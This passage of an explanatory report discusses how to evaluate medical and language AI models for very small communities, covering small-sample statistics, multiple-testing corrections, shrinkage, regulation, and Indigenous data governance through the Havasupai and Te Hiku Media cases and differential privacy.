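| Sex | 3.4 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The test showed no clear disparity by age or sex. That is probably right for sex, because the team had built no disparity into the data. The age result is very weak evidence, since the test could easily have missed a gap of 30 points. The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was statistically significant less often, because the smallest racial group contained only about nine sick patients.

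Roy and colleagues class 12 of the 15 characteristics as underpowered, meaning that the observed gap was smaller than the test could reliably detect. Ten of those 12 still reached significance in at least 11 diseases. The detection limit depends only on the smallest group, so the test can pick up differences between larger ones. They write that about 8,000 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points, but the chance in their own simulation was 73%. All 78 groups in the study had fewer than 8,000 people, with a median of 308.

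To look for causes, KAISEN changes some of each patient's data, chosen to stand in for something like poverty, and checks whether the predictions change. It was correct in all 144 cases where the team gave it the right data to change and only one cause was at work. The team then gave it unrelated data in 48 runs where the model was at fault. It never found the cause and gave no warning that anything had gone wrong. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to faulty diagnoses in the records in the other 12. The exact numbers come from simulated patients and may not apply to real ones, but an auditor who picks the wrong data in a real hospital would get no warning either.

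A test can also measure the wrong thing even when the data are good. Suppose a clinic has six patients. A model gives the three from a small community risks of 1%, 2% and 3%, and the other three risks of 4%, 5% and 6%. In each group, only the person with the highest score falls ill. The model ranks the patients within each group perfectly, so the c statistic is 1 for both. But if the clinic can treat only three people and picks those with the highest scores, it will treat the three from outside the community, two of whom stay healthy, and miss the community member who falls ill.

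In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (2026), Wang, Hong and colleagues propose counting every pair that includes at least one member of the group. In this example, the model ranks four of those six pairs correctly, a score of 0.67. The team applied the measure to PREVENT, the American heart-risk equations, and found differences between groups that the usual scores had not revealed.

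### No failures in 25 cases

Suppose a hospital tries a model on 25 patients from a small community and it makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

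If a model doesn't fail on any of 25 patients, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, or about one patient in nine, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 patients without a failure. For $n$ patients without a failure, the upper limit is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. In the Llama test in the previous section, none of the 75 English requests produced an unsafe answer, but the true rate could still be almost 4%.

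Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody had in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for subgroups defined by age or sex. When a side effect first appears after a drug goes on sale, the rule can lead to a label that makes it seem more common than it is. The 5% is a convention too, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose another level. At 1%, the limit for 25 patients rises from 11% to 17%.

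When a model does make mistakes, researchers usually give a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true rate. The method should produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula for a failure rate $\hat p$ is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With no failures in 25 patients, $\hat p$ and the width of the interval are both zero, which would mean the test had proved the model perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this formula for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends methods that work better on small samples. One of these is the Wilson interval, which runs from 9% to 39% for 5 failures in 25. It is the default for error rates in meval, a free toolbox for comparing groups (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025). For c statistics in groups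 of up to 50 people, meval also replaces the usual method, which is known to be very unreliable at that size.

Real medical test sets often include fewer than 25 people from the groups this report covers. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested two models that detect a narrowed heart valve on ultrasound. The dataset had 599 scans with a diagnosis, 27 of them from Black patients, and each of its three official test sets contained four or five of those 27. One model's c statistic for Black patients was 0.50 in two of the test sets and 1.00 in the other. For another measure of that model's accuracy, the 95% interval was 21 percentage points wide for white patients and 67 to 100 points wide for the other groups.

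### Counting events instead of people

The observed-to-expected ratio, which shows whether a model predicts too few heart attacks or too many, depends on how many heart attacks there were. Ten heart attacks give nearly the same precision whether they happened among 100 people or 10,000. If $O$ events occurred, the 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by this factor to the ratio multiplied by it:

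$$e^{1.96/\sqrt{O}}$$

The table's last column shows how long it would take to observe that many cases of a disease that one in 10,000 Greenlandic speakers develops each year.

| Events | Uncertainty either way | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a factor of 2.4 | 1 |
| 10 | a factor of 1.9 | 2 |
| 50 | a factor of 1.3 | 9 |
| 100 | a factor of 1.2 | 18 |
| 200 | a factor of 1.15 | 35 |

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes, drawn repeatedly from a large dataset, to see when the results became reliable. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. A small community may never reach that number for a rare disease, but a large enough error can be detected with fewer events. In the remote Aboriginal cohort, the ratio of 2.5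 was based on 68 coronary events, which gives a range of about 2.0 to 3.1, so chance can't explain the error.

### When everyone takes the test

A very small community can remove sampling error by testing everyone. If a model reads eye scans for all 50 people with diabetes in a village and gets 5 of them wrong, its failure rate on those 50 scans is exactly 10%.

However, the village needs to know how the model will do on next year's scans. If the model has a 10% chance of misreading each scan, it will usually make between 1 and 9 errors in the next 50. The 5 errors already observed were subject to the same chance variation, so they could have come from a model with a true error rate of 5% or 20%.

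A newspaper named the English hospitals with the highest and lowest death rates, based on all of each hospital's patients. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, reanalyzed the figures for 152 hospital trusts and found that death rates varied more among small trusts than among large ones, as chance predicts. A small hospital is therefore more likely to come top or bottom of such a ranking even if its care is average. The same is true of a small community when groups are ranked by how well a model serves them.

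### False alarms among many groups

If a model fails for 5% of patients overall, 5 failures in a group of 25 suggest that it may do worse for that group. If its true failure rate in the group were also 5%, the chance of seeing 5 or more failures would be only 0.7%, well below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The result is less convincing if this was one of 20 groups. When a model works equally well for all 20 and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

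$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which meval uses, keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. With 20 groups, the most extreme result needs a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.25%, to count as significant. The group with 5 failures in 25 is no longer significant, though it would be with a sixth failure. KAISEN uses the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. That seems more suitable for a first search, when missing a group the model fails is worse than checking one it serves well.

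Running fewer tests also reduces false alarms. Comparing every pair among 20 groups takes 190 tests. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group once with people who differ from it, which takes 20. They compare young women with older men, for example, so a gap could be due to age, sex or both. A community that already suspects a problem can do better by choosing the one comparison it cares about before anyone sees the results. It then needs no correction for multiple tests.

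Algorithms that discover groups search through far more than 20 candidates. As Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) write in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, small groups are "both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance", so a discovered group needs to be tested on new data.

### Borrowing from other groups

Statisticians can also use what they know about other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. This is called borrowing strength, or shrinkage, because it pulls extreme results toward the average. The analyst treats the earlier knowledge, called the prior, as if it were a number of extra cases. If a group has $n$ cases with a failure rate of $\hat p$, and the prior is worth $m$ cases with a rate of $p_0$, the combined estimate is

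$$\frac{n\hat p + m p_0}{n + m}$$

Suppose the prior carries the same weight as 40 cases with a 5% failure rate, or 2 failures. Adding the group's own 5 failures in 25 cases gives 7 in 65, so the estimated failure rate falls from 20% to about 11%. If the group had 50 failures in 250 cases, the estimate would fall only to about 18%, because the group's own data would outweigh the prior.

Whether 11% is a better estimate than 20% depends on how much the groups differ. If all groups have a true failure rate of about 5%, the 5 failures were mostly bad luck and 11% is closer to the truth. But using this prior in its usual mathematical form means assuming that only about one group in 560 has a failure rate of 20% or more. That may be reasonable for hospital wards in one city, but not for a community whose language the model has never learned, where the calculation would understate the failure rate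 by about half.

*Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) found that shrinkage lowered the average error across all subgroups in simulated drug trials. But for some subgroups in which the drug worked differently, one method's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 78% of the time. Without shrinkage, the figure was at least 94% for every subgroup.

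Models can perform much worse for minorities. In the United States, national school tests don't publish a group's average for a state if fewer than 62 of its students took part. In some years this rule has left out American Indian and Alaska Native students in more than 40 states. In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) simulated such tests to see whether data from other states could help estimate the missing averages. The standard model assumes that the difference in scores between, for example, Hispanic and white students is the same in every state. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time in similar states and 50% of the time in dissimilar ones. They never contained the true average for American Indian and Alaska Native students in South Carolina.

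Yavuz and Kaplan's own method estimates how much each of these differences varies between states, and borrows less where the variation is large. Its intervals contained the true value 93% of the time in both sets of states. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true average, on a 500-point scale, in the states that differed most.

| Students sampled from the group | Standard model | New method |
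|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 8.5 points | 22.3 points |
| 3–10 | 5.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 10–30 | 8.7 points | 7.8 points |
| More than 30 | 6.4 points | 5.2 points |

The new method was more accurate than the standard model for groups of more than ten students and much less accurate for the smallest groups. The standard model had an advantage with the smallest groups because their true averages happened to be near the national average for their group. Even so, the new method's intervals in this simulation were no more precise than those from each small group's own data, though they correctly reflected how uncertain an estimate based on two students is.

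### Why equal scores can mislead

Even with plenty of people, a correct model can score differently on two groups, as the first section explained. Suppose a model correctly divides patients into those with a 2% risk of a disease and those with a 30% risk, and doctors treat only the high-risk group. In a city of 1,000 people, 100 are at high risk. Thirty of them fall ill, and so do 18 of the other 900, so the model identifies 30 of 48 cases, or 63%. In a village of 1,000 people where 500 are at high risk, it identifies 150 of 160, or 94%. The risks are correct in both places, but the model misses a much larger share of the cases in the city. Making the two shares equal would require using a different treatment threshold in each place or deliberately giving people in one of them the wrong risks.

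Equal scores can hide a failure if the records are incomplete. Suppose 20 people in a remote village have a disease. The model flags ten of them, and a follow-up test confirms all ten. Of the ten it missed, two get a diagnosis later and eight never see a doctor. The model caught half the cases, but the records show only 12, so its recorded detection rate is 83%. If the recorded rate in the city is also 83%, the model seems to work equally well in both places.

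Pfohl and colleagues show that when the people in a dataset differ from the population in this way, both separate scores for each group and the reweighted comparisons described in the first section can be wrong. More data of the same kind would not help, because correcting the error requires knowing or assuming how people came to be in the records. In the village, having a nurse visit the people without a diagnosis would be more informative than collecting ten more years of records.

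### What to do when the group stays small

The simplest remedy is to include more people from the group than a random sample would. MIMIC-IV-ECHO, a public collection of heart ultrasounds from 4,579 patients, includes four American Indians. At that rate, a hospital would need about 114,000 patients to include 100 American Indians. Feeney and colleagues therefore suggest recruiting people from small groups directly. Sutariya and Petersen built a test set of chest X-rays this way, aiming for 35 patients with each of 11 diagnostic labels from each racial group. They included only the five largest racial groups, and some of those had fewer than 35 patients with a given label. Choosing patients by both group and diagnosis also changes how common each disease is in the test set, so it can show what share of cases a model catches but not whether the model's predicted risks are right.

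Pooling several years of data adds events, but after 18 years the hospital will probably be using another model. Pooling related communities is faster. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for organizations that use the same model and each test it on their own people. They share only each group's average score and size, not individual records. The method adjusts how much to borrow from the other organizations' results, and data from even one other organization made the estimates more accurate. Its success depends on the communities being similar in whatever makes the model fail. Inuit in Greenland and Canada share the *TBC1D4* diabetes variant, so pooling them makes sense for a diabetes model. It makes less sense for the inherited liver disease, because its variant seems to have arisen in Greenland.

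For the smallest groups, the best option is still to review individual cases, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. Reviewers can also choose cases where they expect the model to fail, such as patients with a known local variant. Because these cases are chosen for their difficulty, failures among them don't show how often the model fails in general. But they do show what to fix, and they are often enough for a clinic to decide not to use the model.

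A developer can also make a model decline to answer when a patient or a sentence is too unlike its training data. This is sensible if a doctor or translator is available. In a village without either, getting no answer may be worse than getting one that is right 80% of the time. Developers should therefore report both the model's accuracy and how often it declines for each group.

Models need monitoring after release because patients and models change, but the usual statistical methods are slow. KAISEN's monitor checks error rates in batches of 1,200 patients. When Roy and colleagues made a model worse for poorer patients, the monitor detected the change in 40 of 48 runs, after about 3,000 patients on average. A clinic with 400 patients a year would take more than seven years to see that many. The monitor also raised 27 false alarms, all in one of the three simulated populations, while seven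 of its eight misses were in another. An alarm threshold that works in a large city hospital may therefore be wrong for a small clinic. A small clinic would do better to record every serious error and investigate it the same week.

### What the law asks for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training and test data for "high-risk" systems to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. These systems include many medical devices but not most translation programs or chatbots. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the place and setting. Under Article 13, the instructions should state, when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. In the 2024 text, the rules were to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems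 and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Greenland left the European Community in 1985, so the Act doesn't apply there directly.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices. It recommends that companies test a device on data that represent the people it is meant for, and report how well it works for subgroups, for example by age, sex, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance does not bind companies, but those that want the agency's approval have good reason to follow it.

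Neither document sets a minimum number of people for a small group. The word "representative" doesn't guarantee one either, because a random sample of a large population is representative even if it includes almost nobody from a small community.

A fixed minimum could help if it made companies recruit more people. But it could also become a reason to publish nothing, as with the 62-student minimum in American school tests. The international PISA tests have a similar rule, requiring at least 30 students from five schools. Publishing "no failures in 25 patients, so the true rate could be as high as 11%" would be more useful than leaving the group out. In a village of 400 people, however, neighbors may be able to identify five sick patients from a published table.

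## Who collects and controls a small community's data

Most of the remedies described so far need data from the community itself, such as the 448 genomes that improved diagnosis in Greenland. Outsiders have often collected such data and decided how to use it. Lucas and colleagues write that gathering more data on minority languages may be "ethically fraught" without the speakers' consent or without giving them a share of the benefits. A dispute in Arizona showed that the same is true of medical data.

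### Blood samples from the Grand Canyon

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon and number about 650, according to Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case*. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into an apparent diabetes epidemic. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the tribe probably wouldn't be interested, but she almost immediately applied for a schizophrenia research grant, which she got. This account comes from the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). There had been no trial, so the court had to view the facts in the light most favorable to the tribe.

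Between 1990 and 1992, the researchers took blood from more than 200 people, close to a third of the tribe. In return, 15 members attended some summer courses for free. The diabetes project soon failed. Diabetes was spreading too fast for genes to explain it, and Markow reported in 1991 that the members' genes varied too little to link them to the disease.

Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the samples, producing at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers, some about schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migrations from Asia. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai's belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. According to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, that belief is also the basis of their claim to be the canyon's guardians.

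Martin learned of the other research and told the tribal council in 2003. That May, the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation. The tribe and 52 of its members later sued. A lower court threw out both cases because the plaintiffs hadn't given facts to support the sums they demanded, but the appeals court reversed this in 2008. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, as Mello and Wolf (2010) report in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*. That is about $17,000 each. The university also agreed to return more than 100 DNA samples.

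Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the donors had consented to the later studies. *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* (Couzin-Frankel, 2010) reports that some donors had signed forms that allowed broad research. Markow has denied any wrongdoing. The tribe maintained that people had given blood for diabetes research, whatever the forms allowed.

Removing the donors' names would not have solved the problem, because a paper about inbreeding among the Havasupai affects every Havasupai, including those who never gave blood. The dispute may also have harmed people's health. Lawyers for some members of the tribe wrote that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the clinic or give blood for a diagnosis, which is dangerous in a community with a high rate of diabetes.

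### 310 hours of Māori in ten days

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It had a large archive of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, but few people knew the language well enough to transcribe them. Software could transcribe them, but only after learning from speech that someone had already transcribed. Te Hiku therefore asked people to read prepared sentences aloud, so it had the text from the start. It offered $5,000 to the community group that sent in the most recordings.

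Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings totaling 310 hours, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). The average was about seven and a half minutes per person, though one woman recorded 4,000 phrases. Te Hiku had told contributors that they would still own their recordings and that it would act only as a guardian. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought that only a Māori organization could have collected so much.

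The first model reached 86% accuracy. A later one reached 92%, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article on the website of NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku used. If accuracy means the share of words transcribed correctly and both tests used similar recordings, errors fell from one word in seven to about one in twelve.

Te Hiku does not publish the recordings, but outsiders can use its software online under a license based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that users must sign a binding agreement. They may not use the software for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build their own collections of Māori language. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who submit recordings keep control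 of them and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service. To access the data itself, an organization must respect Māori values, stay within the contributors' consent, and pass any benefits back to Māori.

As of 2022, no other organization had used the license, and it was unclear how well Te Hiku could enforce it. A contract binds only those who sign it, so the license can't stop a company from collecting Māori speech elsewhere on the web.

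The recordings have also helped Cook Islanders, a smaller population whose language is related to Māori. A researcher from the Cook Islands used them as a base and reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech. In November 2025, Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* described Papa Reo, Te Hiku's seven-year government-funded platform, as a way for smaller Indigenous communities to create their own tools. Te Hiku won that funding in 2019, so it has probably run out or soon will.

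Most small communities could not repeat Te Hiku's ten-day competition. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, or roughly 900,000 people, and their language is similar enough to English in its alphabet, sounds and word construction for existing software to work. Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest coast, had only around a dozen speakers in 2022, and one Makah word can express a whole sentence, as in Greenlandic. If each Makah speaker recorded as much as Te Hiku's average contributor, they would produce an hour and a half of speech in total.

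### The CARE principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles in 2019. It meant them to complement the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but don't ask who benefits. CARE stands for:

- Collective benefit: the community as a whole should gain from the data.
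- Authority to control: the community should govern data about its people, lands and culture.
- Responsibility: those who use the data should be able to show how this supports the community, and help it build its own skills.
- Ethics: the community's own values should determine what counts as harm or benefit, including in future uses of the data.

Under these principles, the researchers using the Havasupai samples would have had to go back to the tribe before studying schizophrenia and migration, even if every donor had signed a broad consent form.

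The principles have no legal force of their own. Kukutai notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognize collective privacy, so a group has no privacy right separate from those of its members. Communities can attach digital labels to material in public collections to state their conditions for its use, but these labels are not enforceable either. The Passamaquoddy of northeastern North America attached such labels to recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress.

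A community's authority over its data includes a right to see data that others hold about it. Māori tribes long struggled to get government data about their members. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a platform called Te Whata gave them vaccination rates for small areas, so they knew which neighborhoods to visit.

The principles don't settle who speaks for a community. In November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig argued that Māori data should stay in Māori hands and not go to big technology companies (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Four months earlier, New Zealand's Māori Language Commission announced that it was working with Google to improve the pronunciation of Māori place names in Google Maps (Tukaki, 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*). In 2022, Te Hiku itself expected to eventually need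 big companies to get te reo onto everyone's phone.

### Open data or community control

The best argument for publishing data and models is that outsiders find errors the makers miss, as researchers in Australia did with the Framingham equation. Te Hiku has also benefited from openness. It built its first speech model from an open one made by the Mozilla Foundation, and it could test OpenAI's speech model Whisper because OpenAI had released it. Te Hiku then criticized Whisper as a case of colonization. Publication also lets people improve a model or build a better one. Joshi and colleagues released their recipe collection, ELR-1000, for this purpose, after paying contributors $8.68 per recipe.

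Withholding data can also hurt the community. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) acknowledges that people who lock knowledge away for fear of exploitation may keep it from their own descendants. The five tribes face this danger because 84% of their members live outside the Far North and depend on online access.

The best argument for letting a community control its data is that nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas Arizona State could return the blood samples it still had. Open data also doesn't benefit everyone equally. Te Hiku argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to use open technology, while a rich company can turn the same recordings into a product and charge the speakers for it. Keoni Mahelona, who runs Te Hiku's technology, compared such products to "taking our land and selling it back to us."

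The two sides conflict more over improving models than over testing them. To test a speech model, outsiders need to be able to run it on suitable recordings, but they don't need the recordings it was trained on. Te Hiku has allowed this kind of test. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes how a sound archive at the university is working with Te Hiku to explore the use of its transcription tool. A test on the archive's recordings is an external validation, and neither organization has to publish any audio. But an outsider who finds that the software fails on some dialect can't retrain it without the data.

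A community can't take back data it has published, so keeping the data closed at first and possibly publishing it later seems safer, provided outsiders can test whatever the community builds with it.

### When removing names is not enough

Suppose a health dataset lists only each person's sex and year of birth. In a tribe of 650 people with ages spread evenly over 80 years, about four people share each combination. In a city of 650,000, about 4,000 do. If the dataset also lists a diagnosis that one person in 100 has, about 40 people in the city still match. In the tribe, the three facts nearly always identify one person.

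Some data identify people on their own. Anyone who knows the few speakers of Makah could recognize one of them from a recording. A genetic variant that occurs in only one family identifies the family, and a person's genome reveals a lot about relatives who never agreed to take part.

The strictest common protection is differential privacy. The publisher adds enough random noise to each statistic that including or excluding any one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, so a reader can learn almost nothing about whether a particular person is in the data.

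One person can change a count by at most 1. The usual method for counts therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{0.1} \approx 14$$

The noise is the same size for every count, so it does far more damage to small ones.

| True number of cases | Range that contains 95% of published figures |
|---|---|
| 12 | −18 to 42 |
| 12,000 | 11,970 to 12,030 |

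With this much noise, the published figure for a village with 12 cases would be below zero about 15% of the time, while the city's figure would rarely be off by more than a quarter of a percent. The same amount of noise would have made the vaccination figures in Te Whata useless for small neighborhoods.

At $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4, but one person can change the probability of a result by a factor of 2.7. Privacy losses also add up. If the same people appear in ten yearly tables, each published at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee for all ten is only $\varepsilon = 1$.

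Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about one person, but researchers can still publish conclusions about the tribe, so it would not have addressed the Havasupai's main objection.

### Training a model privately

A model can memorize its training examples, so developers sometimes apply differential privacy to training as well. In ordinary training, each example changes the model's parameters, and harder examples change them more. Private training caps the size of each example's change, then adds random noise to the sum of the changes.

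Suppose a training step uses 990 people from a majority and 10 from a small group. The model already does well on the majority, so each majority member's push has a size of 0.5, compared with 4 for each member of the small group. If the maximum is 1, the majority's pushes stay the same and the small group's are cut from 4 to 1. Even if all the pushes within each group point the same way, they total only 495 for the majority and 10 for the small group. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 is then 1% of the majority's total but half of the small group's. Private training therefore limits the influence of the group with the largest errors, which is the group that Group DRO, described earlier, gives extra weight.

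*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. A model that classified faces by gender was less accurate for Black people than for white people, and differentially private training widened this gap.

Later results are better. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) began with models already trained on large general image collections and used private training only to adapt them. On four datasets, two of them medical, accuracy came within a few percent of the best non-private results. The private medical models had no larger gaps between demographic groups than the non-private ones. For *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale artificial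 intelligence models for medical imaging*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained models on 193,311 chest X-rays. Private training lowered accuracy but mostly did not widen the gaps by age or sex, though there were signs that accuracy fell more for difficult diagnoses and subgroups.

It is therefore no longer safe to assume that private training harms minorities. But these groups were far larger than a very small community, and general images can teach a model a lot about reading X-rays. A model that has to learn Greenlandic from a few hundred sentences gets no such help from other data, so the 2019 result is probably still a good guide there.

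### Access on request

The Greenlandic genomes are stored in the European Genome-phenome Archive, which holds sensitive genetic and health data from many studies. Anyone can read the archive's entry, *Genetic architecture of disease in Greenland is shaped by demographic history*, which gives the number of samples and a way to find out whom to ask for access. To use the data, outside researchers must request access and have the ethics approval mentioned earlier. The entry lists two papers from 2025 that used the data, the main study and one on blood proteins in Greenlandic Inuit.

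Under this arrangement, called controlled access, those in charge can ask applicants what they plan to do and refuse a study that the donors would not have accepted. If the Havasupai had had this power, they could have allowed more diabetes research and turned down the work on migration. But a committee can be slow, or refuse researchers who are likely to criticize it. Once it has handed over a copy of the data, it depends on the recipient to keep the agreement.

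Bringing the model to the data is safer than sharing the data. A developer sends a model to the community or its archive, which runs it and returns only the scores. This suits test data especially well, because models can't memorize questions that stay private. It is harder with closed chatbots, because the community has to send its questions to the company's servers and trust the company not to keep them. Someone in the community also needs the time and skill to run the tests.

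Controlled access can work for recordings too. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) sets the terms for using the New Zealand broadcaster's archive recordings to improve Te Hiku's tools. Nobody may profit from the access or reuse the recordings in ways the parties haven't agreed to, and the material must already have been broadcast without restrictions. The terms also require a review of how well the tools handle dialects and transcribe names that are no longer in use, which a developer without Māori speakers would be unlikely to test.
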